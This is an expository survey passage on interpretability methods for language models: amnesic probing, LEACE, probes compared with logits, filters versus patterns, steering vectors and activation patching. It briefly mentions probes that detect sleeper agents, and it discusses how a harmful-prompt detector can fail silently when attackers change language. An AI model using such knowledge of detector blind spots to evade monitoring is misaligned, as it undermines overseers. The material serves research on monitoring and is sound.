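Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, uses certain properties by removing them from its hidden states. In their method, amnesic probing, they first train a linear probe for a property. If the probe's weights form a matrix W, they then project every hidden state onto the null space of W, so this probe can no longer distinguish the property's labels. A second probe may still find the property in the remaining directions, so they keep training new probes and projecting until a new probe scores within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. They then put the projected hidden states back into the model, and any drop in its accuracy is evidence that it was using the property.

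Projection also destroys other information, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives their results for BERT's last hidden state, which has 768 dimensions. In this experiment the model could see the words it was predicting, so its accuracy before projection was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
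|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

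Parts of speech and phrase boundaries show the clearest contrast. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered the model's prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. Probes could also find the starts and ends of phrases far more often than guessing would, but removing that information did not lower accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removal lowered the model's accuracy, although six is too few for a firm conclusion.

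Two results weaken Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that grammatical relations are important for predicting words. First, their procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions to erase grammatical relations, and removing as many random dimensions did nearly as much harm. Second, they gave the model the correct label back as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had also removed other information that the model needed.

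The finding on phrase boundaries depends on the setting. In training, BERT has to predict words it can't see. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment on hidden words, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it suggests that the model makes some use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess a word from its context.

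### A test with a known answer

It is hard to check whether amnesic probing correctly identifies the grammatical properties BERT needs, because nobody knows for certain what they are. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tests the method on a task where the correct answer depends on exactly two features. In each problem, a noun in a sentence is replaced with a more general, more specific or unrelated one, and the model must decide whether the new sentence follows from the original. "I ate an apple" implies "I ate fruit", but with negation the implication is reversed, so "I did not eat fruit" implies "I did not eat an apple". The two features are therefore how the nouns are related and whether the context reverses the inference.

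One version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, solved 79.8% of these problems. Rozanova and colleagues removed the features from its final hidden state and checked that probes could no longer read them well. Removing the relation between the nouns raised the model's accuracy by 0.06 points, removing the type of context lowered it by 0.09, and removing both raised it by 0.32. They then treated the correct answer itself as a property, and removing it lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

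Taken at face value, the results mean that the model used neither the features that determine the answer nor the answer itself. It might have used some other clue that happens to predict the label, but Rozanova and colleagues consider this unlikely because the hidden states encoded both features so clearly. They attribute the results to the method, which removes relatively few directions from a large hidden state when a property has only two or three values. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect either, so the comparison was uninformative.

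The classifier's nonlinearity may also be part of the explanation. A purely linear output layer could not stay accurate after this treatment, because it would itself be a linear probe that could still predict the answer. RoBERTa's usual classification head has a nonlinear layer, so it may be able to use information that linear probes miss. The size of the problem also varied between models. In another version of RoBERTa, removing the answer lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

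Rozanova and colleagues propose the reverse operation, *mnestic probing*, which keeps only the directions that the probes found and removes everything else. Its results better matched how they had built the task. However, if the model still performs well, this shows only that the retained directions are sufficient for the task, and the model may not normally depend on them.

### What a null result leaves open

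Linear removal can leave the same property behind in nonlinear form. The earlier network has the hidden state (a, b, c) and computes the label y from b and c, although a also equals y. Amnesic probing would remove a. A new linear probe would then fail to find y, but the network would still classify every input correctly. This would show that the network doesn't use a, but not that it doesn't use y.

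Repeated projection can also remove more than necessary, as it did with grammatical relations. Suppose the average hidden states for the two values of a property differ by (1, 1), and the first probe puts all its weight on the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves a difference of (0, 1), so a second probe succeeds and the second coordinate must also be removed. Projecting out the direction (1, 1) would have removed only one dimension instead of two.

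LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) is a cleaner method of this kind. It makes the average hidden state the same for every value of the property while changing the hidden states as little as possible, measured by squared distance. A linear probe trained with a standard convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, can then do no better than a probe that ignores the hidden state. This is because the probe's average loss over the examples with a given value is never lower than its loss at their average hidden state, which is now the same for every value.

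For a property with k values, the averages differ along at most k − 1 directions, so LEACE needs to remove at most k − 1. For the 12 parts of speech, that means at most 11 directions, whereas repeated projection removed 264. Removing fewer directions destroys less unrelated information, which makes a drop in accuracy easier to interpret. But like repeated projection, LEACE removes only what linear probes can find, so it would not harm the network with the hidden state (a, b, c).

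Even a perfect erasure could leave the output unchanged for other reasons. A backup component may take over, or the model may have used the property in an earlier layer, before the researcher removed it. Elazar and colleagues suggest the latter for phrase boundaries. A null result is therefore good evidence only that, on these inputs, the remaining layers did not need the part of the property that linear probes could read.

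### Properties that nobody asked about

Recent models carry a lot of information unrelated to the question they are answering. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked for one-word replies to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They trained linear probes to recover other facts about the image, first from hidden states and then from the highest logits for the reply.

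The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The "target" is the object in the question, and the question usually mentions only some of its properties. "Noise type" is how the researchers degraded the image.

| Property | Guessing | Best hidden state | Top 2 logits | Top 30–40 logits | 15 times as many logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise type | 33% | 100% | 37% | 90% | 100% |
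| Target's colour | 12% | 85% | 14% | 84% | 85% |
| Target's shape | 33% | 100% | 37% | 87% | 100% |
| Target's size | 50% | 89% | 56% | 73% | 87% |

Accuracy from hidden states was close to the ceiling for the noise and the target's shape. Fedzechkina and colleagues say the same of nearly every property, but accuracy was lower for some properties of the background. Across the three models, probes for the colour, size, material and shape of background objects scored between 56% and 87%, where guessing gets 50%. Probes on Qwen's hidden states estimated the number of background objects with an average error of 0.6, compared with 2.0 for guessing. On ordinary photographs, when the question was about something else, a probe could tell whether a person was present with 94% accuracy.

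It is no surprise that such information survives in the complete set of logits. If the unembedding U has full rank, as it does in the LLaMA models that Carlini and colleagues tested, the final hidden state h can be recovered exactly from the logits z = Uh. Any linear probe v·h then has an exact counterpart on the logits,

v·h = v·(U⁺z) = ((U⁺)ᵀv)·z,

where U⁺ is the pseudoinverse of U. What the experiment adds is how few logits a probe needs. Even when the researchers hid everything except the 20 highest logits for each reply, which many commercial services reveal, a probe identified the target's colour 48% of the time.

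Whether the model "uses" the background then depends on what counts as output. The background, or something that correlates with it, shifts the logits of many tokens, so the later layers don't ignore it completely. But most of those tokens have almost no chance of appearing. The top two logits, which normally decide between "yes" and "no", contained almost no information about the background, so most of this information is irrelevant to the answer.

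### Right answers behind wrong outputs

A more striking claim is that models sometimes hold the right answer but give a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B to recall the first of two words, each assigned to its own key and followed by filler text. With 256 tokens of filler, the model was right only 20% of the time. They then took the trials in which it chose a wrong word from about 50 candidates and trained a linear probe to find the right one. On the last hidden state, the probe succeeded in 73.9% of these trials, compared with about 2% for guessing.

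That is the best of four results. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy was 39.0%. In a harder task, where the prompt gives one key three values in turn and asks for the first, it was 35.4% with the shorter filler and 12.4% with the longer filler. The information also appears late, since the probe's accuracy halfway through the network was only 8.3% even in the easiest setting.

Karim and colleagues call this information "present but not used". They count information as used only if it shows up in the word the model chooses, which is a demanding standard. If the right word had a logit of 4 and the wrong one a logit of 5, the model would choose the wrong word even though information about the right one had reached the output. In another run of the easiest setting, the right word's logit was on average 1.8 below that of the highest-scoring wrong candidate, so the right word may often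 have been close to being chosen. The probe shows that the model could have answered better with the hidden state it had, but not that the output layer ignored the relevant direction.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared a probe with the logits in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises in 1,200 trials, half of them with valid conclusions. The model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe on its hidden states, tested on kinds of argument it had not seen in training, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. But the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO" separated them with an AUROC of 0.887, without training a probe.

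The model's errors came mainly from its threshold for answering "YES". For example, if this logit difference were 3 for every valid conclusion and 2 for every invalid one, the model would always answer "YES", but subtracting 2.5 would make every answer correct. In the real model, subtracting a single fitted constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.01 higher than that of the logits, so nearly all of the supposedly hidden knowledge was affecting the output.

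A larger gap between the probe and the logits remained in a spatial task, where the model had to verify an ant's final position after two or three moves on a grid. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone could not reveal whether it was correct. The probe reached 0.704 and the logits 0.587. With four to six moves, both were close to chance, at 0.581 and 0.538.

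In ordinary text generation, hidden states had no advantage over visible features of the answer. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions themselves and tried to predict which ones were correct. With rough keyword-based labels, ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, gave an AUROC of 0.870, against 0.856 for a probe. With labels from two stronger language models and a strict standard of correctness, the visible features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, which could be spotted without the hidden state. A probe's success in this setting therefore can't establish that hidden states contain more information than the visible features, although, as Villuri and colleagues point out, the results don't prove that they contain nothing more.

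The choice of model output to compare a probe with matters just as much for multiple-choice questions. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, used 50 labelled questions to compute the mean difference between hidden states for correct and incorrect answers. They then chose answers by the component of their hidden states along that direction. They tested 12 models on three benchmarks of factual and scientific knowledge, which gave 36 cases. This method scored higher than choosing by the probability that the model gives to the text of each answer in 34 cases. It scored 3.4 to 26.0 points lower than the best result from letting the model choose a letter in all 36. A researcher who made only the first comparison would have concluded that the hidden states contained information about the correct answers that was missing from the models' outputs.

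Their fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The direction beat the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. But a direction computed from the answers alone reached 96% of the original direction's accuracy, so the original seems to reflect how true an answer sounds on its own. The output of the largest Qwen model tested matched the direction's accuracy.

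Two further studies measured how much hidden states add when a detector already has information from the output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probes' signal across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama on multiple-choice questions. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, because the identifier alone already provided almost all the information needed.

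So hidden states contain some information about correctness that the output lacks, but usually much less than a probe's raw accuracy suggests. A probe that finds the right answer is often using information that also affects the logits.

### Detecting a property and explaining behaviour

Some probes, like the detector for sleeper agents, are useful whether or not the model uses the information they extract. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on hidden states to estimate economic statistics. With only a few dozen labelled examples, these linear models were often more accurate than the language model's written estimates, especially for less common statistics. They also helped fill gaps in datasets.

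An explanation of behaviour has to meet a higher standard, because it claims that changing the property would have changed the output. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested detection first and then intervention. A model that can't answer a question may decline or invent something. To predict which it would do, Kazei probed its hidden states before the first word of its response. The probes were more accurate than the best classifier that saw only the question, by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B.

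These results alone don't show whether the direction causes refusals. Kazei then pushed Qwen's hidden states along it, and most invented answers changed to begin like a refusal, but only about a third went on to be real refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without pushing the hidden states, produced refusals equally often. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers correct. The direction therefore appears to control how the answer opens rather than what the model knows, which the probe's accuracy could not have shown.

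A detector can fail for a different reason, because the correlation it relies on may not last. Suppose 90% of the dangerous prompts in a training set are in English and 90% of the harmless ones are in French. A probe that detects only the language will be right 90% of the time. If attackers and other users later write in both languages equally often, the probe will do no better than guessing. If the model ignores the language, this change won't affect its behaviour, so you couldn't tell from its output that the detector had failed.

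Tests of whether models know an answer often contain this kind of shortcut. Many mix easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model's correct answers then come mostly from the questions about the past, so a probe for correctness can succeed by detecting the date. Kazei's test set adds obscure questions about the past, which the model often gets wrong. On this set, the probes for correctness in Qwen beat the best classifier based on the question by at most about 3 points. On the obscure questions alone, they did 2.5 points worse.

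Such a detector transfers much better in some models than in others. Kazei trained probes for correctness on one of three question sets and applied them to the others without retraining. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label. In Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, they largely stopped working.

A detector that reads a direction the model uses has some protection against changes from further training, because changing that direction also tends to change the model's behaviour. But the model may produce the same behaviour in another way that the detector doesn't cover. A detector that reads a direction the model ignores lacks even this limited protection. Marconato and colleagues' twin models make identical predictions but differ freely in the components that don't affect those predictions. Further training could change such components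 without affecting the loss, so a developer who relies on a detector that reads them has to test it again on labelled examples after every update to the model.

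## Why can the best direction for detecting a concept be a poor one for changing the output?

Moving the hidden state along a probe's direction can work poorly as a way to add a concept, even when later layers use the concept, because a good probe also puts weight on directions that contain no information about the concept and only help to cancel noise. Researchers often use probe weights as steering vectors because it seems natural to add a concept by moving along the direction that detects it.

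### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers face the same problem when they interpret classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish between a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from several measurements, and a *pattern*, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because a stronger signal changes only the first sensor. Someone who mistook the filter for the pattern would conclude that both sensors record the signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used filter weights to locate a signal could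 cut the wrong tissue.

For hidden states, the pattern of a yes/no concept is the mean difference, Δμ. The best filter also depends on how hidden states vary among inputs with the same label. The within-class covariance matrix Σ describes this variation. A direction w separates the two groups well if the gap between their average scores, w·Δμ, is large compared with the spread of scores inside each group. This means maximising

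(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Substituting u = Σ^(1/2)w turns the ratio into (u·Σ^(−1/2)Δμ)² / ‖u‖², which is largest when u points along Σ^(−1/2)Δμ. The best linear detector is therefore

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ.

If both groups have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance Σ, no other score, even a nonlinear one, has a higher AUROC than the detector's. Researchers can convert the detector (the filter) into the mean difference (the pattern) by multiplying it by Σ. The two point in the same direction if the noise is equally strong in every direction, but usually not otherwise.

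### An example with correlated noise

Take a hidden state with two coordinates. Within each group, both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The concept raises the first coordinate by 1 and doesn't affect the second, so Δμ = (1, 0). Then

Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1, −0.9) / 0.19.

The second coordinate alone can't be used to detect the concept, but it contains most of the noise in the first, and the detector subtracts that noise. Along the mean difference, the groups are one standard deviation apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.76. Along the detector, they are √(1/0.19) ≈ 2.3 standard deviations apart, for an AUROC of about 0.95.

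For steering, the mean difference can work better than the detector. If later layers use only the first coordinate, a step of length 1 along the mean difference raises it by 1. The same step along the detector is (0.74, −0.67), which raises it by only 0.74. The shortfall is larger in an example by Haufe and colleagues, where the best detector gives a coordinate with no information about the class twice as much weight as the informative one. A unit step along that detector would raise the informative coordinate by only 0.45.

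But the detector isn't always worse for steering. The result depends on what later layers read:

| Later layers read | Effect of a unit step along the mean difference | Effect of a unit step along the detector |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 0.74 |
| h₁ − 0.9h₂ | 1 | 1.35 |
| h₂ | 0 | −0.67 |

In the second row, the network itself cancels the noise, so the detector is the better steering vector. In the third, adding the concept to an input doesn't change the output, but a researcher who steered along the detector would conclude that the concept lowers the output. The hidden states and labels are the same in all three cases, so a researcher can't tell from them which direction will steer best.

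In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared filters and patterns in image classifiers, using concepts they could add to an image, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. Comparing the hidden states with and without the concept gave them its true direction. In every convolutional layer of the networks they examined most closely, on three datasets, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier were, but the weights separated the images better.

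Classifier weights also depend on the scale of each coordinate. If a coordinate becomes 1,000 times larger, so does its entry in the mean difference, but a classifier can get the same score from it with a thousandth of the weight. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling the coordinates first brought the classifier's weights closer to the true direction, though never as close as the mean difference. Their comparison shows how a concept changes the hidden state, but not how later layers respond to that change.

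### From the detector to the mean difference

To find out which directions work best in language models, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions that runs from a detector to the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Here I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that takes full account of the noise, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They also needed λ because they had fewer examples than dimensions, so Σ had no inverse. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-coordinate example τ is 1, and the direction changes from (1, −0.9) at λ = 0 to (1, −0.45) at λ = τ and (1, −0.08) at λ = 10τ.

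A fair comparison must also account for how much steering along each direction disturbs the model's other predictions. Sadeghi and Becker measured this side effect as the average KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. To compare directions, they set the steering strength for each one so that all had the same small side effect, between 0.001 and 0.003 nats depending on the model and concept.

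They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer a little before the middle of each network. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in the log-likelihood of a true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the change in the odds of positive words such as "great" over negative ones such as "terrible".

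In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was best between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference.

A simple calculation explains most of this. It assumes that only the part of a step along the mean difference changes the behaviour. The directions at the detector end of the range had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so most of each step was perpendicular to it. Because these directions disturbed neutral text less, steps along them could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as large for the same side effect, but that doesn't make up for the loss. The calculation correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases. It underestimated the effect of many directions in Gemma, and of intermediate directions for sentiment, so the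 perpendicular part must sometimes help too.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of depth, model and concept, the best range for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best range for detection was, although the two ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer the model towards true answers. The 60 results aren't independent, because neighbouring layers of the same model process the same texts. Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating hidden states towards a direction instead of adding it. The best range for steering was again closer to the mean difference in the four cases where rotation could produce the chosen side effect.

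It is less certain exactly which direction steers best. In Sadeghi and Becker's first sentiment test, an intermediate direction seemed clearly better than the mean difference, by 27% to 56%. But the probe had used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the added phrase, so they repeated the test with matching texts. The table gives steering effects relative to the mean difference for the original and matched texts. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other.

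| Concept and model | Direction at λ = τ | Best direction in the family |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 → 0.29 | 1.01 → 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 → 0.19 | 1.10 → 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 → 1.30 | 1.07 → 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 → 0.22 | 1.31 → 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 → 0.34 | 1.56 → 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 → 0.54 | 1.27 → 0.99 |

With matched texts, the advantage for sentiment disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The numbers for truthfulness in Gemma are large mainly because the mean difference became weaker. Its effect fell by two thirds when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. So the mean difference is a sensible default for steering, but small changes to the setup can make another direction better.

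The gap between detecting and steering was smaller for a third concept, whether the model would fail to answer a factual question correctly. Steering along the mean difference made the models say "I don't know" more often, especially on questions where their wrong answers had varied between attempts. On those questions, abstention rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 32, 28 and 18 points when steering along the detector's direction.

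Filters and patterns also need different maps to transfer from one model to another. If a linear map M turns model A's hidden states into approximations of model B's, a steering vector v becomes Mv. A probe w must score B's hidden states as it scored A's, so it needs a map R from B's hidden states to A's and becomes Rᵀw. Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. These percentages are only roughly comparable because they measure different things and the maps fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral text.

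### Predicting whether a direction will steer

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the angle between a detector and a steering vector shows if the detector can also steer the model. The test used questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Gemma 2 2B made up an answer about 70% of the time, even though, from the fifth layer onwards, a probe could perfectly separate these questions from questions about real things.

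They built a refusal direction by subtracting the output weights of words such as "Yes" and "The" from those of words such as "No" and "cannot". This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a detector built in the same way from cautious and confident opening words, and −0.06 with the mean difference between the two kinds of question.

These small cosines are weak evidence of any special separation between the directions that detect a concept and those that change the output. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.02 for this model's 2,304 dimensions, so they would be nearly perpendicular by chance alone. Even the two detectors had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other.

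The cosine of 0.12 may also come from the choice of words. Both word lists count "I" positively and "The" negatively, while "It" is positive in one and negative in the other. If the output weights of different words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. The overlap could also help explain why Galeone and colleagues found similar values, from 0.12 to 0.20, in four models.

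They conclude that the cosine doesn't predict whether steering will work. They also tested a second behaviour, whether the model wraps its output in code formatting. A single direction from the output weights both detected the formatting and removed it every time, but a detector built from hidden states was nearly perpendicular to that direction too. So the cosine was close to zero both for a behaviour that was easy to steer and for one that wasn't.

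The steering experiments are more informative. Adding the mean difference between invented and real things made the model refuse less often, the opposite of the intended effect. A mean difference captures everything that differs between two sets of prompts, and later layers may not respond to it with the behaviour the researcher wants. The word-based detector did better, raising refusals from 60% to 85% in a small test with 20 invented things, compared with 80% for the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it. The difference is one question, so this test is no evidence that the detector steered worse than the refusal direction.

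Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested whether the model's output layer gives a better predictor. The method applies the output layer to an earlier layer's hidden states (the *logit lens*) and counts how often the correct next word ranks first. Billa then steered each layer of Gemma-2-2B with a mean difference and measured how much the probability of a target word rose.

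For five kinds of task, such as arithmetic and capital cities, the correlation between this accuracy and the steering effect across the 26 layers was between 0.72 and 0.87. Both tend to rise with depth, and after controlling for depth, the correlation for all five tasks together was 0.51. Trained probes didn't help in choosing a layer because they were more than 93% accurate at every layer, even in early layers where steering had no effect.

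Comparing 24 concepts instead of layers gave correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. These correlations are partly due to concepts that the output layer couldn't decode at any depth and that steering couldn't shift. Without those concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 in two smaller models and at least 0.84 in the other three. The measure also fails when there is little room for improvement. For gender, the logit lens was right half the time, but steering added only about one percentage point to the probability of "she", which was already about 40%.

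Billa's explanation is that the output layer responds to the added vector roughly as it would to any other part of the hidden state, so steering works if that vector itself favours the target word. This explanation fits tasks with a one-word answer better than others. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests on a Llama model, the effect of steering on sentiment, measured on the next word, grew from 0.30 at layer 10 to 1.14 at layer 28. Over the same layers, the effect on truthfulness, measured on whole answers, fell from 0.46 to 0.01. They set the side-effect limit separately at each layer, so the sizes are only roughly comparable, but the trends are opposite. Steering for truthfulness seems to need later blocks that can still respond to the change.

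### Working backwards from the output

Instead of starting from labelled hidden states, a researcher can choose a change in the output and calculate which direction would produce it. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), in *Observable Propagation*, start from a difference between logits, such as "she" minus "he". They write it as u·z, where z is the vector of logits and u has a 1 for "she", a −1 for "he" and zeros elsewhere. If the rest of the network were a matrix A followed by the unembedding U, then

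u·(UAh) = (AᵀUᵀu)·h.

The vector AᵀUᵀu is the direction of h that this logit difference depends on, and no other step of the same length changes the difference more than a step along this vector. In the two-coordinate example, the vector would be (1, 0) if later layers used only h₁, and (1, −0.9) if they used h₁ − 0.9h₂, regardless of the noise in the data.

The method needs approximations because a real transformer isn't a product of matrices. Dunefsky and Cohan follow one path through the network at a time, such as a particular sequence of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block). They treat the amount of attention between tokens as fixed and replace each nonlinear step with its derivative at a chosen point. The method can therefore miss effects that come from changes in where the model attends. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, the head that the method ranked first for "she" against "he"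 had little influence when they tested it with patching.

Even without a labelled dataset, the directions can still show what information a model uses. Dunefsky and Cohan computed a second direction, for the choice between "nurse", "teacher" or "secretary" and "programmer", "engineer" or "doctor". Its cosine similarity with the pronoun direction was 0.97 when both were computed along similar paths from an early attention head. This suggests that the model uses much the same information about a name to predict a pronoun and an occupation. A similarity this high is very unlikely to be chance in 2,048 dimensions.

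They also compared their directions with ones learned from data. For pronouns, the component along their direction explained 94.5% of the variance in the model's logit difference. A regression needed 60 training prompts to match that, and the mean difference from the same prompts reached 89.9%. For the party of American politicians, their direction explained 42.7%, the regression 29.5% and the mean difference 6.1%. However, they tested their own direction on all 80 names and the other two only on the names left out of training. These results show that the directions track the output, but they don't show that changing the activations along them steers it well.

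Shafran and Geva's causal probes combine the two approaches. They learn a concept from labels but can use only directions that the output is sensitive to.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Even when steering works, its success doesn't identify a unique vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument. If v₀ is in the null space of the Jacobian J, then

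J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

Adding v₀ changes the steering vector but not its first-order effect on the output. If later layers depend only on h₁, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) work equally well, even though the second points mostly along a coordinate that has no effect. So a steering vector's effect on the output isn't enough to show that the vector is the model's unique representation of a concept.

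How much freedom this leaves depends on the size of the null space that all the compared prompts share. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that this shared space is large, but it could be very small if the sensitive directions vary with context as much as Shafran and Geva's results suggest.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of the space is null in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They collected hidden states from 200 prompts, computed the covariance and counted the directions with almost no variation as null. This method measures how much hidden states vary along each direction, not whether later layers use that direction. In the tiny network of Makelov and colleagues, it would count the dormant coordinate as null and miss the disconnected one.

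The number of prompts also limits the result. The covariance of 200 hidden states has rank at most 199, so the method would find at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions null even if later layers read all of them. The published percentages also contain an arithmetic error. For one layer of Llama, Venkatesh and Kurapath report 57 active dimensions, for which their formula gives 98.6%, not 94.3%. Dividing by 1,000 instead of the number of dimensions gives the published figures. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify that the directions without variation are also in the null space of the Jacobian.

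Their own measurements of the logits suggest that many of these directions do matter. They added a perpendicular vector of the same length to each steering vector. This moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as the steering vector itself had. A null vector would not have moved them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point instead to a second comparison, in which replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits more than adding the perpendicular vector did. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a change √2 times as long as adding the perpendicular one. If the logits responded equally to every direction, adding would therefore have 1/√2, or about 0.71, times the effect of replacing. The measured ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen. It was lower in Llama, at 0.47 to 0.68, because the steering vectors there moved the logits further than the perpendicular ones did.

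The main experiments measured traits such as politeness in the generated text. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the average trait score by less than 0.2 standard deviations in nearly all cases, which Venkatesh and Kurapath treat as negligible. However, the random vectors had length 1, while the steering vectors were mean differences that the researchers had not rescaled. If a steering vector had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by less than 6°, so we would expect similar results.

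The test also requires that steering change the trait, because two vectors that do nothing will look equivalent. Steering clearly changed the logits, but the evidence that it changed the traits is much weaker. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot trait scores for steering strengths from 0 to 3 but don't give numbers for the change from unsteered text, and their tables compare only the steered outputs with each other.

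One result suggests that the effect was small. For sentiment in Llama, two steering vectors that point in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54) gave scores only 0.19 standard deviations apart. If the first had made the text much more positive, the second should have tended to make it more negative. In another test, the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness differed by about 0.7 standard deviations after the researchers added a perpendicular vector. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but it is hardly evidence that the vectors were equivalent.

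The algebraic argument doesn't depend on these experiments. To single out one steering vector, a researcher needs a condition beyond its effect on the output, such as choosing the shortest vector with the desired effect or the one that matches how real hidden states differ. These two conditions can select different vectors. For example, if later layers read h₁ − 0.9h₂, the mean difference (1, 0) and the shorter vector (0.55, −0.50) both raise the output by exactly 1.

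## Can an intervention make an ignored direction matter?

Patching along a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. The patch itself may create the effect by turning variation that later layers ignore into movement along a normally inactive direction.

### How a patch can activate a silent coordinate

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, (a, b), and the output equals b. The direction a is disconnected because its value varies between inputs but later layers don't use it. The direction b is dormant because later layers do use it, but its value is 0 on every real input.

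If one input has the hidden state (a, b) = (1, 0) and another has (0, 0), copying the whole state from the first into the second gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. Copying only a gives the same result, and copying only b changes nothing.

Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2 instead. The patched state is

h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target)v.

The component of (1, 0) along v is 1/√2 and that of (0, 0) is 0. Replacing the second with the first changes the state from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so the output rises from 0 to 0.5. The two inputs differ only in a, but the patch raises b by half of that difference. If v makes an angle α with the a-axis, the patch raises b by cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°.

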